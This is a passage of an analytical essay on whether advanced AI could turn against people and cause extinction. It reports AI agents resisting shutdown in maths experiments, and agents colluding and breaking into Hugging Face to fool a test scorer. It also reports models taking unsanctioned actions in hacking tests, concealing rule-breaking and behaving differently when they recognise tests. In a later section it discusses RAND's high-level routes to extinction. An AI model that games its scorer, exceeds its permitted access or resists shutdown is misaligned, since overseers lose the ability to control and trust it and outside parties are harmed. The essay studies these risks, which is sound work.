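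A proof is either valid or not, so the Navier–Stokes result can't settle this point, and METR's finding is explicitly about well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz, who is far more alarmed than Kapoor and colleagues, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The rejected papers came from models available earlier in 2026, though, and the field is moving so fast that even a six-month-old failure may be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which would test this.

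AI also still makes mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Questions with pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness: for 16% of its 2,876 visual questions, none of the eight models tested gave a correct answer in three tries. That figure predates the addition of the newer GPT-6 Astra.

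Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Google reported in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) that models had made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. AI research also consists mostly of text and code, so a system that miscounts mugs may still be excellent at it.

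Inconsistency is a more serious obstacle than poor vision for any machine that has to work unsupervised. If a system gets each step of a 50-step plan right 98% of the time, it completes the plan without a mistake only 36% of the time. A system that can notice and fix its mistakes does much better, which is partly why AI has advanced so fast in programming, where a failed test reveals the error. But a system trying to seize power would have few chances to try again after a mistake.

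### A test of one sceptic's prediction

As recently as November 30, 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been no instances of self-improvement in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea. El Louadi wrote that experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, that every major advance had come from people, and that progress had been smooth, with no inflection point.

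Newer evidence counts against the claim about the smooth line. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures less than five months later, and METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, before El Louadi had finished the paper. El Louadi had argued that companies were making progress simply by using more resources, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

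His evidence was weak even at the time. He calculated the line in his main chart from the growth in computing power, not from the models' measured results. His formula assumes a smooth relationship between computing power and performance, so the chart could hardly have shown an inflection. His other chart shows that yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But the gains had to shrink, because scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were already near 90%.

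El Louadi's narrower claim was that no system had shown sustained, open-ended and *autonomous* self-improvement, and by METR's and Anthropic's accounts, none has yet. AI that makes human researchers twice as productive is new and important, but it falls short of what Good described. The paper was wrong to treat the absence of autonomous self-improvement as evidence that its early stages weren't coming.

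### From a superhuman researcher to a danger to everyone

None of these forecasts gives a date for human extinction. Mowshowitz lists several moments that people confuse when discussing "timelines": when AI reaches some level of skill, when it changes the physical world, when AI research no longer needs people, when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, when machines are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. After the November update, Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others use them to mean something much milder.

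Some people who know METR's work best think the later steps could follow quickly. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects AI systems produced by such a feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity very easily. Paul Christiano, who is married to Cotra, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls that timescale an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

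Cotra's expectation depends on several steps beyond building a superhuman AI researcher. The researcher would have to find improvements faster than they get harder to find, and skill at designing AI would have to carry over to biology, strategy and deception, where there are fewer automatic checks to learn from. The resulting system would also need a reason to act against people and some way to act in the physical world. Each step could fail or take years, so even if the researcher arrives in 2027, the danger could follow at almost any time or never arise.

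The institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe would slow some of these steps much more than others. A company that wants to sell a drug designed by AI has to wait for clinical trial results. A machine trying to release a pathogen would not need approval, though it would still need a laboratory, or people willing to work in one.

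## Whether machines would turn against people

A machine that outperforms every human scientist could still be harmless if it had no tendency to harm people. Whether it would have such a tendency depends largely on how training shapes it. Philosophers have argued about this since the 2000s, and since July 2026 they have had some real incidents to consider.

### How a trained system comes to have a goal

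After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an automatic process strengthens whatever led to high scores. After enough rounds, the model keeps working at a task, gets around obstacles and tries a second approach when the first one fails. "Goal" here means only this pattern of behaviour. In the same sense, a chess program has the goal of capturing the other side's queen, although nobody thinks the program is conscious.

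The pattern can be wrong because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), mentions an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. The pattern can also be wrong when the reward is sensible. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, collecting keys had nearly always led to opening chests, so the reward did not distinguish between the two.

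*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) applies this confusion to shutdown. Suppose people want a system to switch itself off, and training gives it some reward for each step in that direction. If the system comes to value the steps themselves, it may keep taking them forever, because switching off would end the rewards.

Something similar happens in today's models. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models that attacked the website Hugging Face in July. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, the scoring program gave it full marks, and training reinforced what it had done. Such cheating became more common over the training runs leading up to the attack.

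### Ten maths problems and an off switch

Suppose an AI system has ten maths problems to solve and values nothing except the number it solves, at one point each. After the fifth, its operators announce that they are about to switch it off. If it lets them, it ends with 5 points. If it has an 80% chance of blocking the shutdown, it can expect

$$5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 9$$

so it tries to block it. The calculation contains no fear of death and no resentment of the operators. Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

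Suppose the system also values doing what its operators ask, at 6 points. Accepting shutdown is then worth 5 + 6 = 11, more than the 9 for blocking it, so the system stops. But if the list has 1,000 problems instead of ten, blocking shutdown is worth 5 + 0.8 × 995 = 801, and 6 points for obedience are too few to change the system's choice. Whether a machine resists therefore depends on how much it values other things compared with the work it has left, and most of the philosophical dispute is about those relative values.

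*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, meaning they managed to answer later problems anyway. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over literally everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

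Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was to replace the model with a better system. Much of the original resistance probably came from confusion between two instructions, since the models also had orders to finish the list. No one could have been hurt in the experiment, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do when the stakes were high.

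### Means that suit almost any end

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that efficient goal-directed systems would share certain drives whatever their main goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from changes, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down. A machine whose goal is to make many paperclips, for example, has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal to making few, because it can predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

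Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the argument about shutdown doesn't require a claim about what most agents want. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping early makes success less likely, and this follows from the goal itself.

Bostrom paired the thesis with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A chess program, for example, scores each position by how good it is for its own side and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the program will search as deeply and as fast as before, but it will try to lose.

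Marc Andreessen, the investor who asked what would falsify the fear of AI, also objects that the feared machine has to be brilliant and stupid at once, clever enough to conquer the world but unable to see that filling it with paperclips is a foolish aim. The usual reply is that the machine would know people regard the aim as foolish but would have no reason to care. Similarly, a fraudster succeeds partly because he understands what his victims want.

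Andreessen's objection does work against stories in which a machine misunderstands its orders. In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. People now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the systems usually grasp what the instructions are for. The orthogonality thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and training might make some far more likely than others.

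### The inference Thorstad rejects

Thorstad thinks that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence runs separate claims together. He distinguishes three:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

The argument for extinction needs the third claim, but most of the reasoning given for that claim supports only the first. Many people pursue money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad concedes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

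To go that far, a machine would have to give very little weight to what happens to people, or enough weight to some other goal to override everything else. In the maths example, that means a weight on obedience close to zero or a list of 1,000 problems. Misalignment alone isn't enough, since a machine that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong, but points out that many of the known examples, like the agent with the keys, involve very simple systems. He expects such mistakes to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in more varied surroundings.

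In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025), also a philosopher, answers an earlier version of this criticism. He represents ignorance about a machine's goals by treating them as randomly drawn, and defines power as having a wider range of outcomes to choose from. He proves that on several versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the option that gives it more power. But in many real choices, the options can't be ranked this way. An agent that is content with most outcomes will mainly want protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that likes very few outcomes will want a better chance of getting those. Nobody can predict which kind of power an agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent it is.

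The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal, so the prediction is much stronger in this case. This is a problem for Thorstad's comparison with people, because no ordinary person has a realistic chance of ruling the world. Thorstad partly anticipates this point. He thinks most people would turn down such power anyway, which seems true, though some people in history would have accepted it.

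Tarsney also thinks Thorstad demands more than the argument needs. Even a 50% chance that a superintelligence would be inclined to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". On this view, the burden is on developers to provide good evidence that they have trained the tendency out. But Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole case for catastrophe, because he thinks it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason they might be. Power-seeking often produces useful results that earn a reward, so a developer who penalises it whenever it is visible may reward a system for doing it discreetly.

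### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. In the best-known theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that keeping more options open is better under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. In a simplified version of the proof, a system can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If its preferences among the ten are random, there is a 10% chance that being off ranks first, so staying on is better under 90% of possible goals.

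Thorstad replies with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with 91 harmless ones. In each of them, the system only counts sheep and can never leave. There are now 100 states, and 91% of random goals favour going to Dreamland. If the theorem predicts how machines behave, developers can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that is absurd, as Thorstad thinks, then counting states is not a good way to predict what a machine would do.

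He makes the same point about a man who could help an old woman across the road but could also rob, blackmail or murder her, so most random rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. But his parents didn't choose his values at random, and developers don't choose a machine's at random either.

This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But training that isn't random may still favour systems that seek power. Developers reward persistence, resourcefulness and finished tasks, all of which are easier for a system that acquires more access than it was given. Thorstad has shown that the case for catastrophe is missing a premise about what training produces, but that premise could still be true. Mathematics can't settle whether it is, so researchers have to study how real systems behave.

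### What the models did in 2026

The most authoritative survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control entirely, but are improving in the relevant areas. The contributors disagreed about where this leads. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* says that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

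That survey came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a hacking test, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

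The agents could already produce correct-looking answers without solving the problems. But they expected the automatic scorer to detect this, so most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to defeat. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

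METR found that many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely stopped them, though one agent refused to take part. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did so. GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer is less reassuring because a model can answer an ethical question correctly and then act against that answer deep into a frustrating task.

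Anthropic's models have been involved in incidents too. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge 43 times, with internet access on and safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. But when Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found only four incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. In those four, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

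The rates of about one in five and about one in 120 million are compatible because most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking and gave the model little opportunity for it. Neither figure measures how often a model would misbehave in an office.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the documentation for a later model, it attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. The rating depends on a series of claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The rating stayed at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complains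 that such ratings are "a function of vibes". Anthropic doesn't translate "low" into a percentage, so nobody can compare it directly with Hubinger's 10%, which also concerns far more capable systems.

### Early warning or badly designed test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when measured against the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier. She is comparing the number of agents involved, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their willingness to deceive. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep operating inside an AI company without its knowledge. The agents in the attack mostly tried to fool a scoring program and put very little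 effort into fooling people, but she thinks they could easily have done the reverse.

Others blame the test. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, says in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* that people built a test that rewarded only results, relaxed the security around it and underestimated the model. The failure, he says, wasn't "that the AI wanted to hack something". OpenAI similarly describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them off course. When it repeated the hacking test, using the instructions and software of its commercial products could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

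Some of the behaviour may also be role-play. A hacking contest encourages a model to act like a hacker, and a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat its targets as unreal. Anthropic took a related view of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had broken rules and sometimes concealed having done so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned task "by unwanted means" and had no unrelated hidden goal.

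The lack of a hidden goal is less reassuring than it sounds, because instrumental convergence predicts that even a system with a harmless assignment will seek access and resources that help with it. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 66 as expressing a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, though METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely. This looks like a small, real case of Thorstad's second claim. Nothing in the incident resembles the third, since the agents were trying to get a passing grade, and one that found it could shut down Hugging Face's machines chose not to on ethical grounds.

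The agents' attitude to their own survival also fits the theory better than the films. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that this sacrifice was rational because its own chances of success were already close to zero, which suggests that it valued survival only as long as survival could still help. But other agents gave up a real chance of passing to help their "peers", which the theory doesn't explain if each agent pursues its own task. OpenAI believes that the agents' improvised messaging grew out of training with an official tool for working together, but giving up a chance of passing goes well beyond messaging.

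### What would tell the two readings apart

The two sides mostly agree about what happened in July, so more detail about it won't settle much, but they expect different results from new experiments.

One experiment would give agents like these the passing grade partway through. If they only wanted the grade, they should then stop gathering credentials and access. If they carried on with nothing left to gain from the test, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal that persists beyond the task. Researchers could also look for the same unwanted aim across unrelated work, such as programming, translation and bookkeeping, because a badly designed hacking test can't explain misbehaviour in bookkeeping.

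A further experiment would compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested and when it believes the situation is real. If the bad behaviour is role-play, it should become rarer when the model believes real people would be hurt. If the model is hiding something, the behaviour should become more common when the model believes nobody is checking.

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

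An invented example shows why the direction matters. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The audit will then find a rate of

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

which is about a fifth of the true rate in real use. If the model instead treats tests as games and behaves better in earnest, the audit will exaggerate the danger. Without knowing which is the case, a reader can't tell whether a good result should be marked up or down.

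### Do stories about hostile AI make models worse?

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous robots and essays that predict an AI takeover. If a model learns how an AI is supposed to behave partly from such text, it could learn to turn against people.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI changes how it behaves. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All the models were trained on the same ordinary text, but the researchers added artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly for some and behaving well for others. Given scenarios with a safe option and a harmful one, the model trained only on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Adding documents about bad AI raised this to about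 half, while adding documents about good AI cut it to 9%. Later training to turn the models into helpful assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

So the good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, possibly because ordinary text already depicts so many hostile machines that a few more make little difference. This is encouraging because writing better documents is much easier than solving the alignment problem in general. But the models were small, the documents were artificial rather than real novels, and picking an option in a described scenario is very different from carrying out an attack.

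An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested a model's actions as well as its answers. Nathan Hu, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on documents describing Claude as prone to cheating on its tasks made the model more likely to cheat, even though the documents didn't demonstrate how. Standard training afterwards removed the most serious cheating.

Imitation of stories can't easily explain why cheating increased during OpenAI's reinforcement learning, when the models had already been trained on novels and were being rewarded for results. Stories may affect how a model behaves at first, but a scoring program that rewards cheating can still teach it to cheat. If imitation were the main cause of bad behaviour, the role-play reading would be largely right, and changing the training text might fix most of the problem.

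## Whether a hostile machine could kill everyone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked entirely in software, where an attacker loses little by failing and can try again within seconds. To kill all 8.3 billion people, a machine would have to act in the physical world, on bodies, crops and power stations on every continent. The most detailed public study of whether a machine could do this is probably "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation published in May 2025.

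### Three routes to extinction

Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and looked only at whether it could. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Then they tried to prove themselves wrong. They took three dangers that many people already consider existential, and worked out what an AI would have to do to make each one kill every human being. The collapse of civilization didn't count. (The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the work as wargaming, but by Vermeer's account it was closer to a feasibility study.)

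| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, with existing weapons | Too few warheads for so many scattered people |
| Engineered disease | RAND could not rule it out | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Yes, in principle | Making a vast amount of gas without being stopped |

On nuclear war, RAND's team considered what would happen if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions themselves couldn't reach everyone. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. RAND's reasons for doubting that nuclear weapons could end all human life are specific and seem sound, although some news coverage still treats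 it as settled that they could. These reasons apply only to present arsenals. Edward Geist, also at RAND, agreed in a discussion covered by The Debrief that today's weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, but he thought a country could build an arsenal that might if it wanted to.

The team worried more about disease. They concluded that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. They couldn't say whether this made extinction likely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), people, not an autonomous AI, would still oversee and carry out the attack the team outlined.

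The least expected result involved industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make every year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, however much an AI accelerated it. The report calls the release of such gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. This is the route that most clearly could kill everyone, but a sufficiently determined government might also manage it without AI.

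### Four abilities and the time to notice

From these cases, the team drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

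They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that someone will create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. Axios gives a similar list, saying that current systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

RAND expects some warning, mainly because each route takes many large steps. Factories have to produce the gas and a pandemic has to spread, which gives people time to notice and react. Atmospheric monitoring has already detected a much smaller release. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and within a year they had traced much of it to eastern China. A plan to release 300 million tonnes over 20 years would emit more than a thousand times as much each year.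 But the illegal releases had started about five years before anyone reported them, and a machine that had corrupted the monitoring data might hide its releases for longer.

Warning also helps only if somebody is watching and can respond. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on later RAND exercises about a virus scenario involving advanced AI. Its proposals for governments include better biological surveillance and early-warning systems, which suggests that the present ones aren't good enough to rely on.

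### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Some forecasters count a population below 5,000 as extinction, and to reach that point a catastrophe would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity. Killing 90% of people cuts the population to a tenth of its size, and it would take more than six such cuts in a row to get from 8.3 billion to 5,000.

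Later reductions in the population would also be harder than early ones, because a disease or famine first kills the people it can reach most easily. The survivors would include islanders, people with unusual immunity, submarine crews and anyone who had isolated themselves in time, and by then all of them would know that something was trying to kill them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 isolated communities survive the initial disaster, and that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it destroys them all is

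$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose the attacker can return to every surviving community twice more, with the same 99% chance each time. Any one community then has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting through all three attempts, and the chance that even one of the thousand is left falls to about 0.1%.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker can keep going, which is why RAND's fourth requirement matters. Present AI runs on electricity and chips that people supply. RAND considers an AI that uses drones to spread a pathogen, and says that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". A machine that attacked now would probably destroy itself before it had killed everyone.

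The team says an attacker might get around this problem by combining several methods, so that each kills people the others miss. It adds that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, points out that some of the Earth's past cataclysms might wipe people out if they happened now. But disasters on that scale are very rare, and a small population that survived its first few centuries would probably have started to grow.

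### Laboratories, supply chains and planning permission

Toby Walsh, who ranked the ways AI might kill us all, thinks the scenario in which a superintelligence turns the planet into paperclip factories confuses intelligence with power. The machine would need planning permission, he writes in CNA, and even if it got that, residents would sue and activists would block the bulldozers. He compares the factories to data centres, which people are increasingly resisting.

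Walsh is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, since clever people often fail to get their way. But his comparison with data centres is less reassuring than he intends, because companies keep building them. Rajan Anandan, an investor who interviewed Stuart Russell on stage in November, put the industry's capital spending at a trillion dollars a year. The projects also have owners, lawyers and bulldozer drivers who want them to go ahead. Public resistance would work much better against a machine that had to act alone and in the open than against one whose plans made money for people.

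Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, describes obstacles that are harder to overcome in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. If a good design were enough, he says, developing drugs would be easy. He adds that people can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet, but that such weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

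History partly supports him. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both trained scientists and a lot of money. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed a little over a dozen people. But the police didn't stop the cult from making the gas, which it had already used in an earlier attack. The cult's incompetence therefore saved more lives than the controls did, and an advanced AI might be more competent.

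Walsh also cites a rule of biology that viruses which spread easily tend to be less deadly, because a victim who dies quickly has little time to infect others. Smallpox was an exception, since it spread easily and killed around 30% of the people who caught it. The tendency comes from natural selection, which wouldn't constrain a designer in the same way, so it is better evidence about natural pandemics than about RAND's scenario. Walsh himself thinks the danger became more concrete recently, when researchers at Stanford used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to create 16 new viruses.

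### A trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can measure whether AI can help people past the practical obstacles. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

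The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the ordinary internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other 77 also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

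The AI group did better on some lesser measures. It got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which a beginner may not know enough to spot.

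These results are decent evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that it gave no help, because so few people finished. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

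The trial is even weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. A far more capable system could choose an expert to help it instead of a beginner, direct automated equipment, or notice a wrong sequence before anyone ordered it. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, which include obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the separate steps into one process and hiding the work. The finding most likely to carry over is that fluent answers to biology questions are poor evidence of success in a laboratory, where even a superintelligence would need people or equipment to do the work.

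### Could a superior mind find another way?

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks an AI could trick people into doing the physical work it needs done. He told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, that scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter model fooling a scientist into building and releasing a virus. Nate Soares doesn't think an AI would need to trick anyone, since it might run an automated biological laboratory itself.

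Larsen's claim is fairly easy to check. Researchers can test whether people carry out harmless tasks for an AI without asking what they are for, and how often they become suspicious. Small risks of exposure add up in a long plan. If a scheme needs 20 unwitting helpers and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that nobody does is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

That is too risky for a machine that gets only one try, but worth attempting for one that could blame a human criminal and start again. The laboratories also watch for dangerous conversations. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The model was the safeguard against a person's request in that case, so a model that was itself trying to mislead a scientist would require a different kind of check.

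More broadly, Soares replies that RAND and Xing are examining the wrong kind of machine. He fears "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes", because it could start from almost nothing and develop better weapons of its own. The Week's *AI* quotes Russell comparing superintelligence to the arrival of a superior alien race. Nobody would know what the aliens were going to do, only that they would take over. Walsh finds this reasoning annoying. As he describes it, the argument likens people to a family dog trying to imagine thermonuclear war, so no human objection can ever count.

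Unforeseen methods exist. A physicist asked in 1900 to list every way to destroy a city would have left out nuclear fission, but could have said correctly that no future weapon would create energy from nothing. Superior intelligence also gives no advantage where there is nothing left to discover. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful ten-year-old, whereas the best chess program would beat any grandmaster from an equal start. Soares assumes that the physical world is more like chess, with many strong moves that no human has found. That seems right for biology and software, which people only partly understand. It is less obvious for tasks like moving 300 million tonnes of gas, which take a great deal of material and energy however clever the planner is.

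The reply is dangerous because it works equally well against every objection. If a critic shows that a disease wouldn't reach some island, the defender can answer that the machine would use another method, whether or not one exists. The reply therefore adds no evidence that a machine could succeed. It shows only that a critic who has ruled out three routes can't conclude that there is no fourth. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable mind "handwaving", and thinks it is fine in conversation but not as a basis for laws, which need a chain of physical evidence.

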